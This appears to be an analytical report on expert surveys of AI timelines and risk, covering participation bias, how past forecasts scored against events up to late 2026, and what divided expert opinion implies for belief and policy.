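Michael and colleagues advertised the survey rather than drawing names at random. They announced it on Twitter, in Slack channels, on WeChat, and in an email to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. They also wrote personally to senior authors and handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin.

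Of the respondents, 37% heard about the survey through Twitter and 21% through the ACL email. Michael and colleagues think Twitter is probably one of the largest sources of bias, but they can't correct for it because nobody knows how many of the 6,323 authors used the site. They add that researchers form many of their impressions of the field on Twitter, so its users' opinions are worth knowing even if unrepresentative.

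Membership records allow a rough check on other characteristics:

| | Respondents | ACL members |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 35% |
| Asia/Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| China | 3% | 9% |
| India | 1% | 5% |
| Students | 35% | 53% |

The check is rough because many members, especially students, have not published two recent papers. The share of women, 25%, was close to the share at a 2017 ACL conference.

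Pollsters often correct an imbalance by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Among US respondents, 61% agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 51% of all respondents. Americans made up 58% of the sample, so about 37% of everyone else must have agreed. If Americans had made up 35%, total agreement would have been (0.35 × 61) + (0.65 × 37), or about 45%.

This correction assumes that the people who answered from each region resemble those who did not. Only about 26 respondents came from Asia and the Pacific, and each would have to count more than three times for the group to represent a quarter of the field.

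The Metasurvey's respondents were also mostly academics (73%), with 22% in industry. This imbalance matters most for questions about industry itself. Among the academics, 82% thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of those in industry. A sample split equally between the two groups would still have shown 70% agreement, not far below the published 74%.

### How AI Impacts looked for participation bias

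For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues sent invitations to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. The published share of researchers who gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or similar disempowerment was 47%. If we assume nothing about the 85% who did not respond, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7% to 92%.

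The team tried to attract people with no special interest in the subject. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The paid group responded much more often, so the team offered everyone $50. The survey took about 16 minutes, and the team sent at least four reminders. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so any serious bias must have come from the decision to take part.

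To look for such bias, the team used public information to compare 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not.

| Group | Participation |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average |

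Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that "most groups responded at similar rates", but the rates in the first three rows differ more than that suggests. Uneven participation distorts a result only if the groups also hold different opinions. For most of these characteristics, the team found no significant link with forecasts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The largest exception was that respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39% of the people whose forecasts the team compared by region. If the 84% in the table applies to them, their true share was about 46%, and correcting for this would make the overall forecast less than a year earlier.

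Earlier teams found similar patterns. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and ruled out a large bias from the characteristics measured, but not from others. In a 2019 survey of conference authors, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had lower h-indexes (a measure based on a researcher's publications and how often they are cited). *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) describes the overrepresentation of academics as common in surveys of AI talent.

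None of these comparisons can detect a difference of opinion between people who look the same on paper. For example, two professors in the same department might have the same number of citations, but one completes the survey because she finds questions about superhuman machines interesting, while the other deletes the email because he finds them silly. The comparisons would show no bias in this case.

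When Müller and Bostrom invited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, to take part in their survey, he refused and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". They then chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed each one for an answer, which is rare in this literature. Three responded. All three expected HLMI earlier than the mean for their group, and two of them also expected it earlier than the median. These answers don't suggest that the survey missed many sceptics, but the other 25 still had not answered, and the firmest sceptics were probably among them.

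Grace and colleagues also note that only 10.3% of their respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This limits how much enthusiasts could have affected the results. Even if every one of them was among the 38% who gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower that share only to 31%. However, nobody knows how many non-respondents had thought a great deal about the subject, and a milder interest could also make someone more likely to reply.

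AI Impacts could learn more from its existing data by comparing people who answered the first email with those who answered only after several reminders. If the late respondents were more sceptical, the people who never answered might be more sceptical still. A stronger test would be to offer a random sample of non-respondents a much larger payment, enough to persuade most of them to answer.

### How LEAP chose its panel

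The LEAP team did not try to represent everyone who publishes on AI. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and drew up lists for four groups:

- **Computer scientists:** highly cited authors of different ages, and authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences
- **Economists:** highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of an existing panel of US economists, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI
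- **Industry:** contributors to leading models, and staff of AI companies that had raised large sums
- **Policy:** research staff at institutions prominent in debates about AI

They added people from *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI and another 172 whom invitees had recommended. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so joining the panel is a much bigger commitment than filling in a single questionnaire.

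About 7% of the 4,013 people on the main lists completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for the policy group and 3.5% for industry. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by 4% between the second and the third.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. The team defined these ties broadly, to include anyone whose employer had received funding from the movement. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

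The team corrected for these differences with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking reweights respondents so that the sample matches the invited group on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until the sample closely matches on all of them. Correcting only for affiliation with effective altruism would give each affiliated respondent a weight of about 0.5 and everyone else a weight of about 1.2.

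Raking made no substantial difference to LEAP's results, which suggests that the number of effective altruists on the panel did not skew them much. The result is less reassuring about company staff, because raking uses the few who joined to represent the many who did not. An engineer who expects her company to build AGI within two years may have little time for monthly surveys and little need for $2,000. If such people declined more often than their colleagues, weighting the answers received could not reveal it.

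### What happens when the population changes

A survey team has to decide whose opinion it wants before response rates matter. Three surveys from 2026 covered groups that differ sharply from conference authors or LEAP's experts. In February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on threats to humanity's survival, polled the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March. In August, a team at the AI company Anthropic asked company staff and American adults largely the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in October.

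| Group | Answer | Comparison group | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | AGI as likely as not by 2033 | LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | 2050, if AGI arrives this century |
| Summit attendees | 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | AI conference authors, 2023 | 5% chance that AI will cause it |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | 40–60% chance that AI will cause it | AI conference authors, 2023 | 5% |
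| Anthropic staff | 91% expect AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | US adults, August 2026 | 39% |

The first three rows give median answers.

#### The summit

When the surveys were held can't explain why summit attendees expected AGI so much earlier than LEAP's experts, who answered two or three months later. Differences in how the surveys defined AGI could make either group's dates later. The summit defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. That includes physical work, which LEAP left out, and some attendees said they would otherwise have given earlier dates. LEAP's requirements that the system be on sale and that most panellists recognise it as AGI might add a few years to its date. But they would have to add 17 to explain the whole gap, and more if LEAP's date included the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century.

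The spread of the answers also suggests that the choice of respondents affected the results. None of the 59 attendees gave a date later than 2045, so all of them expected faster progress than LEAP's median expert.

A comparison with the 2023 AI Impacts survey is less clear. When researchers in that survey had to name a year, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2043, ten years later than the summit's. Progress since then could account for that gap, since forecasts for HLMI had moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. But the summit's definition of a fully automatable job was nearly identical to the one AI Impacts used for full automation of labour (FAOL), and the median date for FAOL was 2093, 60 years later than the summit's. Some of that gap must come from the summit asking about 90% of occupations instead of all of them, because almost anyone can think of a job that will be very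 hard to automate.

On risk, the wording probably mattered more. The summit question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment from *any* cause, so attendees could include nuclear war and engineered diseases in their 25%. They could also include milder forms of disempowerment, which the AI Impacts question excluded by specifying "severe". The survey does not show how much these differences added. Still, the summit brought together people who work on existential risks, and someone who puts the chance of such a disaster at 1% is much less likely to choose that career, so people's estimates of the risk helped determine who attended.

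#### The Harvard audience

At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the dangers of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after. Soares co-wrote the paper on the results, so he had an interest in the outcome, although the answers were anonymous.

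Kestin and Soares took their question from the AI Impacts survey but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes and no chance if somebody does. If she also thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will intervene, she would answer 50% at Harvard and 25% in the AI Impacts survey. She would have to be 90% sure of intervention for her second answer to fall to 5%. Dropping the assumption could therefore easily halve an estimate, but is unlikely to cut it to a tenth.

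The answer format may have raised the estimates too. Respondents chose from seven bands, only two of which lay below 20%. A researcher who would have written "5%" might have ticked the band from 5% to 20%, which was counted as 12.5% in the analysis. Estimates may also have risen in the two and a half years between the surveys.

Another question is better for judging how unusual the audience was, because other surveys used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Opinion may have shifted since then, but a rise from 40% to 93% in two years is hard to believe. People who attend an evening talk about AI killing everyone mostly take the idea seriously already.

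The talk itself raised the audience's mean estimate of the risk by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Before Soares began to speak, that estimate was already 34 points above the researchers' mean. Among those who had heard little about the subject, 60% gave a higher estimate after the talk and nobody gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher estimate, and two gave a lower one.

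#### Anthropic's staff and the public

The gap between 91% and 39% is the one least explained by wording or date. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff members and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions in the same month. Chance can't explain a 52-point gap between samples this large either.

Even identically worded questions do not always allow a fair comparison. Sacher and colleagues also asked people how much of their current work AI would be able to do by 2030. More than half of the staff said at least 80%, compared with 5% of American workers. A programmer and a nurse who agreed about the future of AI would still answer this question differently, because their jobs differ. The question about a Nobel-level discovery avoids this problem because everyone is forecasting the same event.

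Among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in each group, so the two did not seem to have different theories of the economy. They differed more in their experience of AI. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

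The staff may expect more because they know more, since they work with the newest models every day and many of them can see what the next ones will do. But people who expect a great deal from AI are also more likely to apply to an AI company, and those who stay have a financial interest in its success. Anthropic could partly separate these explanations by surveying new employees on their first day and again a year later. Self-selection would explain most of the gap if new employees arrived with the same expectations as their colleagues. A rise in expectations during the year would point more to experience inside the company, but also to the influence of colleagues.

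## How earlier expert forecasts turned out

In August and September 2025, the LEAP team asked its panel whether AI would help to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Within about a year, OpenAI had published a machine-checked solution to one of these problems. By late 2026, several other sets of AI forecasts could also be checked, at least in part, against what happened.

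### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The LEAP question was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

Murphy and colleagues would answer "yes" if there are "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found by AI", or found by people who "testify to substantial AI assistance". Assistance is substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". If CMI makes no credible report, the answer is "no".

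In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Experts with low forecasts tended to think the problems needed deep new concepts, which language models could not supply. One quoted CMI's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

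Some low forecasters also noted that people had solved only one problem in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another in the 15 years to 2040 is about 45% (1 − e^(−15/25)). A solution without AI would not count, so 30% was a reasonable answer for someone who expected AI to make little difference to the pace of mathematics.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the equations can "blow up" even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

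LEAP's question is still open because it depends on what the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) reports. CMI's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". CMI's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but still looked forward to a "rigorous human understanding" of the proof.

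TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that CMI will consider awarding a prize only after a solution has appeared in an approved outlet, withstood at least two years of scrutiny and won broad acceptance. Several forecasters who gave low probabilities had argued that this rule made "yes" almost impossible by 2027 or 2030, however good AI became. But LEAP's wording requires a credible report of a solution, not a prize. If the organisers wait for the prize anyway, the 2027 question will resolve "no", even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

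### How to score a forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

If LEAP's question for 2040 resolves as "yes", the two experts at the edges of the middle half will score:

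- 81% forecast: (0.81 − 1)² ≈ 0.04
- 30% forecast: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

If it had resolved as "no", they would have scored about 0.66 and 0.09.

Because the errors are squared, an expert can expect the best score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is 30%. If she says so, she can expect an average score of (0.3 × 0.49) + (0.7 × 0.09) = 0.21. If she says 81% to seem bold, she can expect about 0.47, which is much worse.

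A good score on one question is weak evidence of skill, since someone who gives 81% to everything would have scored just as well. The first expert gave the event an 81% chance and the second gave it 30%, so the event should increase a reader's trust in the first relative to the second by a factor of only 2.7 (0.81 / 0.30).

The three deadlines show how much a score can depend on the resolution rules:

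| Deadline | Median expert's forecast | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The median expert forecast for 2027 will look either badly wrong or almost perfect, depending on how the organisers interpret a statement from CMI. The forecast was badly wrong if judged by the mathematics alone.

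### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

AI researchers had expected to wait even longer for a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, and received about 250 answers per task. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. In the pooled forecast, all but six tasks had at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, and solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of the six.

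AI Impacts eventually posted results from its fourth round, which it ran in December 2024 with over 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the round's median date for solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. The LEAP experts' answers eight months later imply a 50% chance by about 2038, if their probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2040. Part of the difference may be due to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, between the two surveys.

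The 2016 round also covered tasks that AI has since mastered. The survey had no judges to decide when a milestone had been met, so the events in this table are the closest matches.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% likely by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | 2019: the program Pluribus beat leading professionals |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not achieved by 2022 |
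| Write Python code for a simple algorithm | 2016 | 2024 | 2021: OpenAI's Codex |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023: GPT-4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 | 2050 | 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the top human score on the 2024 paper |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model unaided | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | By the end of 2025, AI had passed a human baseline on a set of similar tasks |
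| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | About 2054 | 2026: Navier–Stokes |

The forecasts for poker, code and essays were one to three years too late, which is good for predictions made before anyone had built a modern language model. The large errors were in mathematics, where the forecasts were about 25 years too late for the Putnam and 28 for the Millennium problem. The researchers seem to have assumed that tasks that are hard for people would also be hard for machines. But mathematics has an advantage for AI that many easier jobs lack, because a computer can check a proof and developers can then train a model on its own successes.

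The forecast for laundry was too early. In 2022, the fastest research robots folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, far slower than a practised shop worker. The 2016 respondents also expected that by 2022, AI using only video of the screen would match the best players of the computer game StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar came close in 2019 but received game data through a special interface, and DeepMind then moved on to other work. Forecasts about what is feasible are hard to check when no laboratory tries to reach the milestone, because outsiders can't tell whether one could have.

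By 2023, researchers seemed to think that the 2016 forecasts had been too early. Grace and colleagues compare the two rounds for 18 tasks, and the forecast dates moved later for 15 of them. Some of this shift was unavoidable, because the team repeated old questions even if AI had arguably met the milestone, and respondents in 2023 could not sensibly give a date that had already passed. The rest may have been a real loss of confidence, which came shortly before progress in mathematics and programming sped up.

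### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A shorter test comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Around the start of 2025, the site asked 421 people to predict results for the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed their answers. The first five rows are benchmark scores.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
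| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too slow |
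| Americans naming computers or technological change as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |

The errors had different causes. On Cybench, many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Many also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion.

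Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of about 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

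Most of these forecasters had professional or academic experience in AI, but usually five years or less, and the AI Digest had found them mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they were not typical experts. They were more bullish than almost any other group, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, but they still underestimated revenue by nearly half.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

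The 2022 forecasting project that asked AI experts and superforecasters about human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its organisers also asked about events only a few years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with results up to mid-2025. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

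| Result by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for domain experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Superforecasters did worse than domain experts on all four rows.

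The same people expected faster progress on green hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so they did not simply underestimate technology in general. Across all the subjects in the tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate.

### How long a task AI can complete

LEAP's forecasts from April and May 2026 are the most recent that can now be partly checked against events. They concern METR's measure of the longest software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

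Just before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast for December was therefore already too low in May, and the experts' forecast allowed for a rise of only about 10% in the remaining seven months. In October, Todd, a LEAP panel member who had predicted 6 hours, judged that his forecast was on track. If he is right, the median forecasts of all three groups will be much too low.

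A longer-range forecast has failed more clearly. In 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, AI reached 94% in September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected 90% or more by 2030.

### Whether any group has been more accurate

Domain experts have tended to forecast AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters and the public. They did so in the tournament, and they were more accurate than the public on FrontierMath. But their lead is not consistent. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same forecasts for METR's measure at the end of 2026, and all three groups in LEAP gave similar answers on the Millennium problems. The published researchers in the AI Impacts survey, who are also experts, were further off on those problems than LEAP's panel of the general public.

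Todd argues that the leaders of AI companies have the best record and were only a little too optimistic. He estimates that events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks bold public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted only one as a success (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

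These verdicts differ partly because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a failure, while Todd counts it as nearly right. Both also chose which predictions to examine. The Ledger looks for the most attention-grabbing ones, and Todd had publicly argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030.

Ranking the groups is difficult in general because, when progress is faster than most people expect, the most optimistic forecasters score best whether or not they understand why. The results are also not independent. Better methods for training models to reason raised scores in mathematics, programming and hacking together, so anyone who foresaw that one development would have beaten the others on many questions. A group would have to stay ahead through a period of slower progress too before we could conclude that it is reliably better.

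### What these results say about automation and extinction

AI's success in mathematics does not show that forecasts of full automation are too late by the same amount. Benchmarks mostly consist of tidy tasks with quick feedback, and Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, which is meant to resemble AI research, is much tidier than the real work. Many occupations also require physical skill, and the laundry forecast was too early. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A professional superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI to a battery, because its capabilities build up first and reach the economy more slowly.

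Short-term accuracy has not shown whose long-term forecasts are right. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. Even if the two groups agreed about next year's scores, they could still disagree about how much those scores matter.

The best-known study of older predictions gives another reason for caution. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the early decades of the field. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to seem urgent but far enough away that few people will hold the forecaster to account. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts.

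It can be rational to keep forecasting a breakthrough 20 years away. Someone who thinks there is a 3.5% chance of a breakthrough every year will always see about a 50% chance of one within the next 20 years. But if the yearly chance really had been 3.5%, there would have been only about a 12% chance of going 60 years without a breakthrough, so people who kept making this forecast should have started to doubt it.

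The forecast wait for HLMI in the AI Impacts series fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, so recent surveys do not simply repeat the pattern. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues regard the move towards earlier dates as a meaningful signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They also warn that these methods share serious limitations, and that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its accuracy. Since 2025, some forecasts about benchmarks and mathematics have resolved, but none about AGI have.

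Scoring can hardly help to compare forecasts of extinction. If humanity reaches 2100 without being destroyed by AI, the tournament's AI experts, who put the chance of extinction at 3%, would have a Brier score of 0.0009, and its superforecasters, who put it at 0.38%, would score about 0.00001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters considered survival only about 3% more likely than the experts did, so survival would be very weak evidence that they had judged the risk better.

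## What divided expert opinion implies about transformative AI

Forecasting track records cannot yet show whose view of transformative AI is right, so people argue about what the disagreement itself implies. Some say it means that no confident view is justified. Others say governments should guard against a catastrophe that many informed people take seriously, whether or not experts agree. Some critics think the surveys are too weak to guide policy at all. The Metasurvey makes the more modest claim that a survey shows what a field believes.

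### The case against confident claims

When forecasts are far apart, they can't all be close to the truth, and the spread sets a minimum on how wrong they are on average:

average squared error = variance + (mean forecast − truth)²

Suppose three researchers expect AGI in 2035, 2045 and 2085. The mean is 2055 and the variance is (20² + 10² + 30²) / 3 ≈ 467. Their average squared error equals this variance plus the squared gap between the mean forecast and the actual arrival date. That squared gap can't be negative, so whenever AGI arrives, their average squared error will be at least about 467, which corresponds to a typical error of about 22 years.

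Real forecasts also differ widely. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. If the evidence supports a single probability, at least one of these groups is about 30 points or more away from it.

Philosophers have asked how a person should respond when a peer, someone equally well placed to judge, disagrees with her. The best-known example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) is a restaurant bill. Two friends equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. On the "equal weight" view, each should now think the two answers about equally likely. On the "steadfast" view, a person may reasonably keep her original belief. Other philosophers take positions in between. Some say, for instance, that a friend's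 denial that 2 + 2 = 4 is no reason to doubt it.

The equal weight view is easy to misapply to dates. If one researcher is sure that AGI will arrive in 2030 and an equally competent colleague is sure of 2100, each should take both dates seriously rather than settle on 2065. Disagreement therefore supports a wide range of dates, not confidence in a date in the middle.

"Disagreement scepticism" extends the idea to whole communities. Sceptics argue that when many able people have worked hard on a question for a long time without agreeing, and neither side is better placed to judge, anyone who knows this can't rationally stay confident in an answer. The argument applies equally to confident predictions that AI will transform society and to confident denials.

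The best reply is that few survey respondents fit this description. They spent about 15 minutes on the AI Impacts questionnaire, and few had thought a great deal about how very capable machines would affect society. Someone who has studied the question for years can reasonably give their answers less weight. But this reply doesn't apply to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where, as Sarma and colleagues note, superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured argument.

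Scientists also often hold firm when their peers disagree, and many philosophers of science think this is good for progress, according to *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025). If everyone gave up an idea on meeting a capable opponent, nobody would develop unpopular ideas far enough to test them. That is a good reason for a researcher to keep working on an idea, but not for a government to rely on it. Philosophers also disagree about whether peers should move towards each other's views. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin defends the view that they should, after another writer had published an "obituary" for it.

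Experts who disagree about dates still share some beliefs. Most of the Metasurvey's respondents, for example, thought that automation could plausibly transform society this century. Sarma and colleagues trace much of the remaining dispute to three questions: whether scaling is enough, how quickly AGI would spread through the economy, and how quickly AI would improve after matching people. Two experts who expect AGI in 2032 might differ by decades over when it will transform society if one expects regulation and slow progress in robotics to hold it back. Knowing which question divides experts is more useful than knowing the spread of their dates, because it shows what evidence to look for.

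### When many opinions are better evidence than one

A group can be more reliable than its individual members. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majority votes become more accurate as a group grows, if each member is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. Among three people, the chance that all are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time.

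Now suppose that everyone relies on the same evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time. When it does, each person has a 75% chance of being right, and when it misleads, only a 25% chance. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), but a larger group now helps much less:

| Number of people | Majority is right, independent judgements | Majority is right, shared evidence |
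|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

However many people join the second group, its majority will be right at most 70% of the time, because nearly everyone will be wrong together when their shared evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this position.

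The same problem affects averages of dates. If *n* people make equally large errors, and the average correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. For the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a correlation of just 0.1 would make the average only as accurate as that of about ten independent people. If each researcher's forecast were typically wrong by 30 years, the average would typically be wrong by about seven months if their errors were independent, but by more than nine years if the correlation were 0.1. A survey's margin of error doesn't include this shared error, because it measures only how precisely the survey estimates researchers' opinions.

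AI researchers resemble the group with shared evidence much more than the independent one. They read the same papers, watch the same benchmarks and follow many of the same people online, so answering a questionnaire alone, as most do, does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes the same point about secret ballots, since voters who never speak to each other may still have seen the same evidence and learned the same methods. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected AI to take longer than it did to solve famous problems in mathematics, which fits this pattern.

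Experts' answers can vary widely around a centre that is wrong, so a wide spread does not prove that their opinions are independent. How they formed those opinions matters more. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four kinds of independence, and which one applies depends on how people influence each other and what evidence they share. To learn more about the future of AI, a survey team should therefore look for people with different sources of evidence before surveying another thousand conference authors. If an engineer who tests unreleased models and an economist who studies how firms adopt technology reach the same conclusion, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two engineers on one team.

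### The case for acting without consensus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates disagreements about what to believe from disagreements about what to do, using the example of a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication would be better for a patient. She may suspend judgement, but the patient goes without surgery in the meantime. Governments are in a similar position with AI, because leaving its development alone is also a policy.

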